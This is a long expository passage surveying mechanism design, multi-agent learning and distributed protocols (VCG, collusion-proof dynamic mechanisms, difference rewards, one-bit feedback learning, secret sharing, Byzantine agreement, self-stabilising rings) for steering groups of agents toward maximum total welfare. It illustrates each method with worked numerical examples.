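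In some markets, competition between resource owners helps align agents with the total. Bachrach and Rosenschein consider identical agents who need access to shared resources, such as storage devices holding copies of the same data. Each extra user of a device adds less value than the one before. In every round, each agent asks a randomly chosen owner for an offer of payment and moves to that owner's resource if the offer beats what it now gets. The allocation converges to the one with the highest total value, in an expected number of rounds on the order of *k* ln *n* for *k* resources and *n* agents. No central authority takes part, and all the value stays with the agents and the owners. The result requires diminishing returns and, when everyone acts strategically, strong competition between the owners.

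### Payments over time

Agents who deal with one another repeatedly can arrange payments in more ways. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends VCG to agents who keep learning new private information. The mechanism charges each agent according to its marginal contribution, and every agent is willing to stay whatever has happened so far. Like VCG, it does not generally balance the budget.

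The mechanism in Athey and Segal's *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (2013) balances the budget. In each round, every agent reports its current circumstances. The mechanism calculates how much each new report changes the total utility that the other agents can expect from then on, compared with what the previous round's reports implied. The reporting agent receives that amount, or pays it if the change is negative, and the other agents split the cost or the proceeds equally.

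An honest agent's report may raise or lower what the others expect to gain, but these changes average to zero, so the expected payment before the report is also zero. The agents who help fund the payment cannot change that average through their own reports, so funding it gives them no new reason to lie. This argument requires that one agent's private information neither directly affects another's payoffs nor helps predict another's information.

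Athey and Segal also give conditions under which the agents need no outside enforcement. The agents must be patient enough, and their circumstances must move among a finite number of states, with every agent eventually returning to every state. An agent that refuses to pay loses the benefits of future cooperation. Suppose an agent owes 40 units now and expects to gain 10 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, the later gains are worth 10δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least 40 if δ is 0.8 or more. Agents must be able to return to every state because an agent permanently in a bad one would have little to lose by leaving.

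This comes close to what the LessWrong commenter asked for, since the members keep total welfare at its maximum and enforce the payments themselves. But the equilibrium relies on each agent believing that the others' latest reports are honest.

Csóka shows how badly this can fail with three or more agents. In his example, Blue and Red learn over several rounds whether they will have a high or a low interest in a final decision. Each of them gains 4 from a "yes" if its interest is high and 1 if it is low, while a third agent, Green, loses 6. A "yes" therefore raises the total only if both interests are high.

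Each round, Blue and Red report the probability of a high interest. Under Athey and Segal's rule, Blue in effect buys and sells this reported probability at a price of twice Red's previous report, and Red does the same at twice Blue's. If both alternate between reporting 1 and 0, they sell when the price is 2 and buy when it is 0. Each receives 2 units every second round, largely at the other members' expense. In a two-round version, each expects 1 unit from reporting honestly and between 2.75 and 3 if both manipulate their reports, depending on the size of the group. They can do this without an agreement, because once Blue reports 0, Red can buy for free.

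### Guarantees against collusion

Csóka repairs the mechanism in two ways. The mechanism now processes reports one after another, so that two agents can no longer exploit each other's outdated reports. It also charges each agent for any expected gain from another agent's report and compensates each agent for any expected loss. If Blue's report raises Red's expected utility by 15 and lowers Green's by 5, Red pays 15, Green receives 5, and Blue gets the remaining 10. Under the original rule, every other agent, including Green, would have paid an equal share of the 10.

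Every honest agent now has a guaranteed expected payoff, whatever the others do, and the guarantees add up to the highest possible total. Colluders can therefore get at most the highest total minus the guarantees of everyone outside their group, which they would have got by being honest. The payments in the pot game had the same property, since a contributor ended with 16 units even if the other three conspired. In *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism*, by Csóka, Liu and colleagues, the guarantees hold even if agents take hidden actions and observe one another's past circumstances. Mikhail Safronov uses the same principle, according to his University of Nottingham page. The agents in each pair compensate each other directly, which under certain conditions removes the gain from misreporting as a group.

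These results are considerably stronger than VCG's, but they rely on a different notion of honesty. Honest reporting guarantees an agent a certain payoff, but the agent might get more by lying if the others report carelessly. Requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy for whole groups has serious drawbacks. Hagen (2023) studied a buyer who wants several units of a good from suppliers with private costs, and found that rules under which no supplier or group of suppliers gains by lying are inefficient and may leave the buyer with no units at all.

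Csóka's repair also requires the mechanism to know everyone's circumstances at the start. *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* (Csóka, 2025) removes this requirement by accepting lower guarantees. In its example, three agents compete for one item. The first agent's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 14, the second's anywhere from 5 to 11, and the third's is always 8. Each agent reports its range of values before learning its actual value. The mechanism guarantees each agent what it could expect if everyone had the same range of values as it does and the item went to whoever valued it most. The three guarantees add up to 9.5, compared with an expected maximum total of about 9.94, so collusion can put less than 5% of the total at risk in this example.

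A version without money repeats the allocation for *T* rounds. Agents keep virtual accounts with one another, and an agent that overdraws its account gets nothing from then on. As *T* grows, the guarantees per round slowly approach those of the version with money. For the first agent, the shortfall over all *T* rounds is about 10.26√*T* ln *T*. Over 100 rounds, this exceeds the whole guarantee of 367 units, and over 10,000 rounds it is still about a quarter of the guarantee. Csóka expects better methods to shrink the shortfall. With the current method, the guarantee means little to members who cannot pay one another unless they interact for a very large number of rounds.

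### Agents that learn to pay each other

All these payment rules come from a designer who knows the structure of the problem. Around 2020, researchers began testing whether agents could work out the payments themselves by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that learn to reward one another. One test was a game called Escape Room, in which an agent gets 10 points for leaving through a door that opens only while another agent pulls a lever. An agent loses 1 point for any move that doesn't get it out, including pulling the lever. Ordinary learners never reached a positive score, because no agent had a reason to pull the lever. Letting them give rewards as an extra action helped only sometimes, since a reward changes the recipient's behaviour many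 games later, too late for the giver to connect the two.

Yang and colleagues therefore separated giving rewards from acting in the game. An agent gives out rewards, waits for the recipients to learn from them, and plays again. It then adjusts its giving based on how much better it did in the new game, minus a penalty for the rewards it gave. Pairs of such agents came close to the best possible joint score of 9. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, one agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

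The results were worse when only one agent could give rewards. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, that agent learned to reward its partner for cooperating while it defected. Their joint score was about −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could use incentives to exploit others, and their agents cannot refuse a reward.

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) objects that such agents create extra reward to give away, with no explanation of where it comes from. In D3C, each agent instead decides how to divide its own reward or loss among the group. The shares add up to 100%, so the budget balances. Agents start almost entirely selfish. They keep their shares while their results are improving and try different ones when their results get worse.

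In one test, four drivers have two routes to work, and the trip takes 65 minutes if they split evenly. A new shortcut tempts all four, and when they all take it the trip takes 80 minutes. Selfish learners ended up with the 80-minute trip, while D3C drivers came close to the best possible average. In the Coins game, each of two agents has its own type of coin. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is its partner's type, the partner loses 2. Under various settings, D3C agents learned to cooperate, lapsed into taking each other's coins, and then recovered. Gemp and colleagues guarantee only budget balance. They support the other desirable properties with design choices and experiments, and their proof that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium holds only under narrow conditions.

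In the pot game, sharing payoffs solves the dilemma over contributions but creates another over whether to share. If every agent keeps a fraction *a* of its own payoff and divides the rest equally among the others, it gains 0.4 − *a* from each unit it contributes. Everyone therefore contributes once each agent keeps less than 40% of its payoff. Suppose all four share equally, and then one goes back to keeping everything it earns. It withholds its 10 units and earns 22, while the other three still gain by contributing. It also still collects a quarter of each of their payoffs of 12, so it ends with 31 instead of 16, and they end with 9 each. D3C also requires agents to broadcast their rewards to one another, but gives them no incentive to report them honestly.

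These experiments involved small groups playing simple games, and in most of them all agents used the same learning method. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Virtual Agent Economies* that methods for small groups, or ones that need access to other agents' internal states, may not work in very large populations of AI agents.

### Proposed markets for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect AI agents to form an economy in which they trade faster than people can supervise, and they want its markets to be designed deliberately. In one proposal, adapted from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, every user gets the same amount of a special currency, and the users' AI agents bid with it for shared resources such as computing power. The auction should pass Dworkin's envy test, which means that nobody prefers another user's purchases and leftover currency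 to their own. The researchers also propose tracing credit back through chains of agents. If one agent answers a user with help from a second, which relied on a third, each earns according to how useful its part was.

Their paper offers designs and arguments but has not yet tested them. The evidence it cites concerns related questions, and some of it counts against the auction. Preliminary studies found that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Tomašev and colleagues concede that such assistants may also bid more skilfully, so equal budgets would not guarantee equal bargaining power. People without an agent would have no say in the auction.

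Even if the auction worked as intended, it would not maximise the total. After we doubled Mary's utilities, the sum was highest, at 34, when she had both the wine and the glass. But with equal budgets, Bob can match any bid she makes for the wine. If he gets it and she gets the glass, the sum is 22. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of loss the "price of fairness". Some members may think fairness is worth the loss, but a society that accepts it has chosen a different goal from the one in the commenter's question.

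The proposals also assume that someone can set the rules of the market and keep them in place. Tomašev and colleagues discuss this for one feature of the market, how far trouble in the agents' economy can spread into the human one. They write that no single actor controls this, so changing it means solving a collective action problem first.

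## Local rules that lead a society back to the highest total

Most of the payment rules in the previous section need somebody to gather reports and work out the best outcome. Under other rules, each agent reacts only to its own situation, and the society still moves towards the highest total. Because the agents keep reacting, some of these rules also bring the society back to that total after a shock, as the recovery test requires.

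### Trading deal by deal

When Bob and Mary swapped the glass and the wine with a side payment, both gained and the total rose. In 1998 the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm showed that a whole society can reach its highest total through such deals. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) gives a short proof for agents that hold indivisible items and care only about their own items.

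They first show that a deal can benefit everyone involved, given suitable side payments, exactly when it raises total welfare. The payments cancel out, so if everyone gains after them, the total must have risen. Conversely, if a deal raises the total, the agents can use the payments to split the increase equally, so everyone gains.

Each deal raises the total, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the items, so trading must eventually stop. It can't stop below the highest total, because moving straight to the best allocation would then raise the total, and some set of payments would make that deal attractive to everyone. The order of the deals doesn't matter, because no early deal can rule out the best allocation. If a shock redistributes the items, trading starts again and ends at the same total.

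However, the deal needed may involve many agents at once. Suppose Ann has a drill, Ben a saw and Cal a ladder. Ann can work only with the saw, Ben with the saw or the ladder, and Cal with the ladder or the drill. Being able to work is worth 1 point to each of them, so the total is 2. The total reaches 3 only if Ann gets the saw, Ben the ladder and Cal the drill. All three would have to change tools, so no single deal between two of them is enough. For example, if Ben swaps his saw for Ann's drill, she gains 1 point and he loses 1, so no price leaves both better off. Agents that looked ahead could reach 3 in two steps, because Ben could then swap the drill for Cal's ladder, but he would have to make the first trade before he could be sure of the second.

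Endriss and colleagues prove that a deal involving any number of agents and items can be indispensable in this way, unless it splits into separate deals between separate groups. For each such deal, there are utilities and a starting allocation from which no other deal raises the total. This is true even if every agent rates each bundle of items as either good or bad. Ten agents can divide 20 items in 10²⁰ ways, so they may never find the deal they need, although every deal they do make will have raised the total.

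Trading is much easier when each agent's utility for a bundle is the sum of its utilities for the items in it. The agents can then pass on one item at a time until each item belongs to the agent that values it most. Trading one item at a time fails when items are worth more together than separately. In one of the paper's examples, the first agent owns two items, which it values at 2 and 3 separately and 7 together. The second agent values them at 3 each and 8 together. Selling both raises the total from 7 to 8, but selling only one lowers it to 5 or 6.

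The theorem also assumes that agents recognise and complete every profitable deal. Endriss and colleagues acknowledge that agents with private valuations may understate their interest and so miss a deal, which is the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified. The equivalence between profitable deals and a rising total also holds only if deals leave bystanders unaffected. For example, two firms can both profit from a deal that pollutes a third firm's water and lowers the total.

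### Rewards that follow the total

In the pot game, every action affects the other agents directly, so an agent needs a reason to take that effect into account. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied large groups of learning programs in the 1990s, proposed giving each agent a difference reward:

*D*ᵢ(*a*) = *W*(*a*) − *W*(*a*₋ᵢ).

Here *a* lists everyone's actions, *W*(*a*) is the resulting total, and *W*(*a*₋ᵢ) is what the total would be if agent *i* were absent or took some fixed default action. If agent *i* switches from action *a*ᵢ to *a*ᵢ′, the second term stays the same, so

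*D*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ) − *D*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) = *W*(*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ) − *W*(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ).

The agent's reward therefore rises by the same amount as the total. In the pot game, with keeping as the default, an agent gets 6 for contributing and 0 for keeping. The VCG mechanism gives agents the same incentive through payments, but a designer can program a difference reward into a machine as its goal, so nobody has to fund it.

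Game theorists call a game a potential game if one function Φ tracks every agent's incentives like this:

*U*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ) = Φ(*a*ᵢ′, *a*₋ᵢ) − Φ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ).

With difference rewards, the potential function Φ is total welfare. If the agents take turns improving their own rewards, total welfare rises at every step until they reach a Nash equilibrium.

That equilibrium may still be poor. Suppose two agents produce a total of 4 if both use an old technical standard, 6 if both use a new one, and 0 if they use different ones. If both start with the old standard, neither will switch, because switching alone would lower the total from 4 to 0.

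Li and Marden's *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization* divides the design of such systems into two steps, defining an objective for each agent and then specifying how the agents learn. A better learning rule can get the two agents unstuck. In logit learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action and picks each option with a probability proportional to *e*^(β*U*), where *U* is the agent's reward for that option and β sets how strongly it favours better ones. In a potential game, the share of time the agents spend in each outcome is then proportional to *e*^(βΦ) in the long run. The two agents both use the new standard about 88% of the time with β = 1 and about 98% with β = 2. However, the higher β also makes them slower to leave the old standard. An agent reconsidering the old standard switches about once in 56 times with β = 1, but only about once in 3,000 with β = 2.

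Difference rewards also require a lot of information. In a wind farm, each turbine affects the air that reaches the others. Calculating a turbine's difference reward requires knowing how much power the farm would produce without it. Engineers understand the airflow between turbines too poorly for this, as Marden, Young and Pao (2011) point out in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*. They looked for a rule that uses only an agent's own actions and payoffs, which it can observe for itself.

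### Content and discontent agents

Under their rule, each agent remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, and is either content or discontent. These are just names for two modes of behaviour, so a turbine can have them too. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small error rate. In every round, the agents behave as follows:

1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, except that with probability ε^*c* it tries a different one. The constant *c* is larger than the number of agents, *n*.
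2. A discontent agent picks one of its actions at random, with equal probabilities.
3. If a content agent's action and payoff both match its benchmarks, it changes nothing.
4. Every other agent adopts the action it just took and the payoff *u* it just received as its new benchmarks. It becomes content with probability ε^(1 − *u*), and otherwise discontent.

An agent with a higher payoff is more likely to settle. Any change in a content agent's payoff, even an increase, usually makes it discontent. It then acts at random, which changes other agents' payoffs and spreads discontent until the whole group is searching at random.

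Now suppose that all the agents are discontent and happen to play a certain combination of actions *a*. The chance that they all become content with it is

ε^(1 − *u*₁) × ε^(1 − *u*₂) × … × ε^(1 − *u*ₙ) = ε^(*n* − *W*(*a*)).

No agent knows the total payoff, but each settles independently, so the probability that they all settle is the product of their individual probabilities, and their payoffs add up in the exponent. Since ε is less than 1, the agents are most likely to settle on the combination with the highest total. The table shows this for Marden and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, with ε = 0.001.

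| What the two agents do | Their payoffs | Chance that each settles | Chance that both settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1/2 and 1/2 | 3.2% and 3.2% | 0.1% |
| One cooperates, the other defects | 0 and 2/3 | 0.1% and 10% | 0.01% |
| Both defect | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1% and 1% | 0.01% |

Mutual cooperation is ten times as likely to last as any other outcome. If ε is one in a million, mutual cooperation is a hundred times as likely to last.

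Once the agents have settled, one experiment is enough to unsettle them all, whichever combination they are playing. Every settled state is therefore about equally easy to leave, and the states differ only in how easy they are to enter. As ε gets smaller, the agents spend almost all their time in the states that are easiest to enter. These states are called stochastically stable, and Marden and colleagues prove that the only ones are those where everyone is content and the total is highest. This maximum need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent would gain by defecting, but the rule still leads to cooperation because agents following it never look for their own best response.

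The proof requires finite sets of actions and a condition called interdependence. However we divide the agents into two groups, each group must be able to affect the payoff of somebody in the other. Marden and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. The first of two agents gets 1/2 from action A and 1/4 from action B, whatever the second does. The second gets 1/4 if both choose A, 3/4 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. The total is highest, at 1, when both choose B. But the only stochastically stable outcome is the one where both choose A, with a total of 3/4, because the second agent's discontent never affects the first agent's payoff. The rule can therefore miss the highest total when one member's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do.

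The rule also needs a common unit for payoffs. Putting all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 means choosing an exchange rate between different members' payoffs, and an agent whose payoffs vary twice as much on that scale has twice the influence on the result.

The theorem describes the long run and gives no recovery time, but we can estimate one from the rule. Suppose two agents are cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with ε = 0.001, and one defects by accident. Both will usually become discontent and play mostly at random for about 1,000 rounds before they settle again. They return to mutual cooperation about 10 times out of 13. Otherwise they stay in a worse state until one of them experiments, which takes more than 500,000 rounds on average because *c* has to be larger than 2. In the pot game, *c* has to be larger than 4, so with the same ε the wait is more than 250 billion rounds. A larger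 ε shortens the wait but weakens the preference for the highest total. The society passes the recovery test, but far too slowly to be practical unless the group is very small.

### Endorsing an outcome with one bit

Agents can do without interdependence if they communicate a little. In *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization*, Menon and Baras (2013) let agents tell one another whether they are content, which takes a single bit. The agents' effects on one another and their communication links must together connect the whole group, and the guarantee still holds only in the long run.

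Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2025), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback*, used one-bit signals in a different way and obtained a guarantee for a limited number of rounds. Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, extended the method to games in which actions also change the state of the world. The agents explore in phases:

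1. Each agent picks one of its strategies at random and keeps to it for many rounds, apart from occasional random actions.
2. From its own rewards, it estimates the utility *U* that this strategy gives it and the utility that its best alternative would have given.
3. If the alternative is better by more than a fixed tolerance, the agent sends a 0, meaning "discontent".
4. Otherwise it sends a 1, meaning "content", with probability ξ^(*C* − *U*), and a 0 the rest of the time. All agents share the number ξ, which is between 0 and 1, and *C* is at least as large as any possible utility.
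5. If every agent has sent a 1, each adds one to its count for the strategy it was using.

After a set number of phases, each agent commits to the strategy with the highest count.

When everyone finds a joint strategy tolerable, the chance that all of them send a 1 is ξ^(*nC* − *W*), which has the same form as the chance of settling under Marden, Young and Pao's rule. Among the outcomes that everyone endorses, each occurs with a frequency proportional to *e*^(β*W*), where β = −ln ξ. This is the formula from logit learning, but here it holds in games without a potential function. If the agents use the logarithm of their utility instead of *U*, they maximise the product of their utilities rather than the sum.

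An agent counts only its own strategies and doesn't know what the others were doing. If several outcomes got similar numbers of endorsements, each agent might commit to its part of a different outcome. Kiremitci and colleagues therefore assume that one outcome is strictly the best and that ξ is small enough for that outcome to collect more endorsements than all the others together. In the prisoner's dilemma with unlimited tolerance, ξ must be below 1/64 to meet their condition.

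The tolerance controls a trade-off between welfare and stability. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1/6, so agents with no tolerance endorse only mutual defection, which has a total of 2/3. If both will tolerate a loss of 1/6, they can endorse mutual cooperation and reach a total of 1. In the pot game, each agent would have to tolerate a loss of 6 units for the group to reach 64. When the highest total is not an equilibrium, agents can reach it only if they are willing to pass up a gain, and they then fail the incentive test.

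Kiremitci and colleagues prove a bound on expected regret, the total amount by which the agents' welfare falls short of the best tolerable outcome over *T* rounds. Expected regret is at most a constant plus a multiple of log *T*, plus a small amount per round because random exploration distorts the utilities that the agents measure. Going from a million rounds to a trillion only doubles log *T*. But the multiple can be enormous, because in their formulas it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of joint strategies, and every additional agent multiplies that number.

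The tests used three agents, each with three actions in each of three states, so each agent had 27 strategies and the group had 19,683 joint strategies. In one test, the best outcome required at least one agent to give up a substantially higher reward available elsewhere. The agents explored for a million phases of 200 rounds each, so each joint strategy came up about 50 times. Averaged over 50 runs, the total rose quickly and levelled off close to the maximum. In another test, where the agents had a tolerance of only 0.001, the total approached that of the best equilibrium instead. These results support the theory, although 200 million rounds is a long training time for only three agents.

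The method also assumes that every signal reaches every agent. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, September 2026) removes this assumption. Agents instead pass their neighbours tables of recent signals and the phase each signal belongs to. An agent combines the tables it receives, discards entries that contradict one another, and uses a majority vote over several phases to decide whether everyone was content. The regret still grows only logarithmically, apart from the effect of exploration, but the agents need to explore longer when the links are poor.

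In the tests, seven agents with three actions each played a game with 2,187 possible outcomes. Three of these were equilibria, none of which had the highest total. Most pairs of agents had no direct link, and each existing link failed 10% of the time. When the tables covered five phases, the agents did almost as well as with perfect communication. With three phases they were slower and more erratic, but with unlimited tolerance they still reached the highest total. With a tolerance of 0.00001, they approached the best of the three equilibria, but this took longer.

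Once agents have committed to a strategy, if one of them takes a wrong action, the others carry on as before and the total is back to normal in the next round. But if a new member joins or the payoffs shift, they keep playing what used to be best. Kiremitci and colleagues also offer a version in which agents never stop exploring, but they explore less and less often, and after a million phases, new counts would take a long time to outweigh the old ones. Marden, Young and Pao's agents have the opposite problem, because they respond to any change in their payoffs, even one caused by a harmless accident.

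### Agents that stop following the rule

All these learning rules assume that every agent keeps following them, but an agent can often gain by breaking them. Kiremitci and colleagues note that an agent that uses a smaller ξ than the others gets more weight in the total that the group maximises. If the others use 0.001 and one agent uses 0.000001, that agent's utility counts twice as much. In the prisoner's dilemma with unlimited tolerance, an agent with more than three times its partner's weight would steer the pair to the outcome where it defects and its partner cooperates. The partner sees only ones and zeros, so it cannot easily tell whether a signal was manipulated or due to chance.

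A cruder method is for the manipulator to send a 1 only after receiving a payoff of 2/3. The only outcome the two agents can then both endorse is the one in which the partner cooperates and gets nothing. A partner with a tolerance below 1/3 would never endorse that outcome, so it is protected from exploitation. But if the manipulator persists, the two agents never agree on an outcome.

Marden, Young and Pao's rule is just as easy to exploit. Suppose one agent in the prisoner's dilemma defects in almost every round, while its partner follows the rule with ε = 0.001. The partner becomes discontent and tries both actions, getting 1/3 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates. It is ten times as likely to settle on defecting as on cooperating, but whenever it settles on defecting, the exploiter cooperates for one round. This changes the partner's payoff and almost always makes it search again.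 After about 2,000 rounds on average, the partner settles on cooperating for a payoff of 0, and it then keeps cooperating for more than a million rounds. In each of those rounds, the exploiter gets 2/3 instead of the 1/2 it would get from mutual cooperation, and the total is 2/3 instead of 1.

The owner of a wind farm can install the same rule in every turbine and has no reason to tamper with one of them. But members with their own interests can choose to stop following a rule, and the partner in this example cannot see that the other agent has stopped.

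## Replacing the trusted centre with protocols and commitments

The centre in the VCG mechanism has two jobs. It collects reports and works out the outcome and payments, and it makes sure everybody complies. Computer scientists have found ways for the members to do most of the first job themselves. The second is harder, because a member who knows what it owes may still refuse to pay.

### Calculating together in secret

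In game theory, a mediator is a centre that only computes. It takes a private message from each agent and uses these messages to work out private advice for each one, which the agent is free to ignore. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) proved that agents can often replace a mediator by messaging one another.

Their method builds on secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented. Suppose one of four agents wants to feed the number 5 into a joint calculation without revealing it. It picks a random line that has the value 5 at zero, such as 5 + 3*x*, and gives the four members its values at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17. Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but one share does not. (Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number, so a single share gives nothing away.)

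A second agent shares the number 2 using the line 2 + 4*x*, so the members receive 6, 10, 14 and 18. Each member adds its two shares to get 14, 21, 28 or 35. These results lie on the line 7 + 7*x*, so by pooling them the members learn the sum, 7, without learning either secret. Multiplication takes more messages, but members who can add and multiply in this way can carry out any calculation, including a search for the highest reported total.

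If the third member lies and announces 40 instead of 28, the other three shares still lie on one line. No other line passes through three of the four shares, so the other members can recover the 7 and see who lied. With only three members, any two shares would lie on a line, so nobody could tell which share was false.

Abraham and colleagues allow for up to *k* colluders and up to *t* faulty members, who may do anything at all. They call a set of strategies (*k*, *t*)-robust if no colluder gains by deviating, whatever the faulty members do. The definition rules out even deviations that benefit only one colluder, since that one may have hijacked, threatened or paid the others. If a set of strategies is (*k*, *t*)-robust with a mediator, *n* agents can reproduce it without one whenever

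*n* > 3*k* + 3*t*.

Two requirements explain this number. First, the *k* + *t* possible deviators must not be able to reveal a secret by pooling their shares, so the agents replace the line with a curve that takes *k* + *t* + 1 points to determine. Second, the honest members must be able to identify the true curve even if all the deviators announce false shares. The true curve would still pass through the other *n* − (*k* + *t*) shares. A false curve could pass through at most *k* + *t* false shares and *k* + *t* honest ones, because one more honest share would make it the true curve. The honest members can therefore always identify the true curve if *n* − (*k* + *t*) is greater than 2(*k* + *t*), which is the condition above.

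*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) showed that smaller groups cannot do this in general without further tools. The table gives the group size needed with two colluders and one faulty member.

| What the agents have | Condition | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels | *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | 10 |
| Private channels, a joint punishment and known utilities | *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | 8 |
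| Private channels and a way to broadcast | *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | 7 |
| Cryptography | *n* > *k* + 3*t* | 6 |
| Cryptography and a trusted registry of signatures | *n* > *k* + *t* | 4 |

In the last three rows, a deviator may still gain a tiny amount. All the rows assume that messages arrive on time.

The punishment can be as simple as refusing to continue. In the last step of a calculation, an agent that receives everyone else's shares and withholds its own would learn the result alone. The 2006 protocol therefore puts the real result in the shares only in some rounds, and nobody can tell which until all the shares are in. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop for good. Suppose the result is worth 10 to an agent if everybody learns it, 40 if only that agent does, and 0 if nobody does. If one round in four is real, withholding brings 40 a quarter of the time, or 10 on average, which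 is no better than sharing. The designer has to know these utilities to choose how often a round should be real.

The simulation reproduces a mediator's weaknesses as well as its strengths. In the choice between projects X and Y, the two supporters of Y gained when both exaggerated to the centre, and they would gain just as much by exaggerating to a simulated one. Abraham and colleagues also concede that they have partly moved the trust from the mediator to the channels and the registry.

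### Agents that work out their own payments

Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, split the work between the agents and a centre. The agents report their values to the centre over a trusted channel and search for the best outcome. The centre then chooses among their proposals and enforces the result.

Agents that want a high total have good reason to search well, but each also wants to pay less. Agent 1 paid 40 for project X because the other two would have chosen Y if agent 1 had been absent. If agent 1 helps work out what they would have chosen, it gains by preventing anyone from finding Y, because the centre would then see no better option for the others than X and charge agent 1 nothing.

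Parkes and Shneidman offer three remedies. The first is to divide the work so that no agent can affect the calculation of what the others could have had without it. Each agent then does best by helping to find the outcome with the highest total welfare. The second is to ask agents only about their own values, as an ascending auction does, and to reject answers that contradict earlier ones. The third is to give each step to two agents. If their answers differ, the centre repeats the step and punishes whoever was wrong. Under each remedy, an agent does best by following the instructions, even if it knows everyone's values, provided the others follow them too. This condition matters most for the third remedy, because two agents who give the same wrong answer will go unpunished unless the centre also makes random checks.

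Later work reduced the centre's role further. *BB-M-DPOP* describes the M-DPOP protocol as the first distributed optimisation method to implement VCG faithfully. Petcu, Faltings and Parkes (2008) considered problems such as scheduling meetings or allocating airport landing slots. Their version needs no central computer, only a bank that can extract payments from the agents.

### Agreeing on the facts

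Members who calculate together must start from the same reports, but a faulty member can tell different members different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, in which a member may behave in any way, including maliciously. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which some of the generals besieging a city are traitors.

Suppose A has to tell B and C whether a payment has arrived. B hears "yes" from A, but C claims to have heard "no". Either C is lying or A told them different things, and B sees the same messages in both cases. B must go with "yes", because A may be honest. By the same reasoning, if C really heard "no" from A, it must go with "no". So when A is faulty, B and C can both be honest and still act on different answers, and no further exchange of unsigned messages can prevent this.

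A fourth member solves the problem. B, C and D tell one another what they heard from A, and each goes with the majority. If A honestly says "yes" and D lies about it, B still has "yes" from both A and C. If A is faulty, then B, C and D are honest and compare the same three messages, so they reach the same conclusion.

A group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so a group of 10 can tolerate 3. With the original method, agreeing on one report in a group of 10 can take 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages, though later protocols need far fewer. Unforgeable signatures remove the limit on the number of faulty members, because C can no longer misquote A. But the members can still agree on a false report, as they will if A tells everybody that the payment has arrived when it hasn't.

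### A ring that repairs itself

Byzantine agreement copes with members that stay faulty, but the recovery test measures whether a society returns to good behaviour after a shock has passed. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, defined a system as self-stabilising if it always reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves and stays legitimate from then on, whatever state it starts in and whichever machine moves next.

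His first example is a ring of machines that take turns, perhaps to use a shared printer. Each machine sees only its own number and that of its left-hand neighbour. With four machines, numbered 0 to 3, the numbers can run from 0 to 3. The rules are:

- Machine 0 may move if its number equals that of machine 3, its left-hand neighbour. It then adds 1, going from 3 back to 0.
- Any other machine may move if its number differs from its left-hand neighbour's. It then copies that number.

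A state is legitimate if exactly one machine may move. If all four machines hold the number 2, only machine 0 may move, and it changes its number to 3. Machines 1, 2 and 3 may then copy the new number in turn, after which machine 0 may move again. Now suppose a power cut scrambles the numbers.

| Event | Numbers held by machines 0 to 3 | Machines that may move |
|---|---|---|
| After the power cut | 1, 3, 0, 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
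| Machine 3 copies 0 | 1, 3, 0, 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Machine 2 copies 3 | 1, 3, 3, 0 | 1 and 3 |
| Machine 1 copies 1 | 1, 1, 3, 0 | 2 and 3 |
| Machine 2 copies 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 |

No machine detected an error, yet only one may now move. This would have happened whatever order the machines moved in. Some machine can always move, because if none of the last three differs from its neighbour, all the numbers are equal and machine 0 may move. The other three machines hold at most three different numbers, so as machine 0 counts upwards it eventually reaches one that none of them holds. It cannot move again until machine 3 has that number, and the number must pass through machines 1 and 2 to get there, so by then all four numbers are equal.

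Recovery is much faster here than under the learning rules, where the same small society could take hundreds of thousands of rounds to recover. But Dijkstra could define a legitimate state by comparing neighbours, whereas a member of a society usually can't tell from its neighbours whether total welfare is at its maximum. Machine 0 also needs a different rule from the others, and Dijkstra describes as crucial the discovery that the machines could not all be identical.

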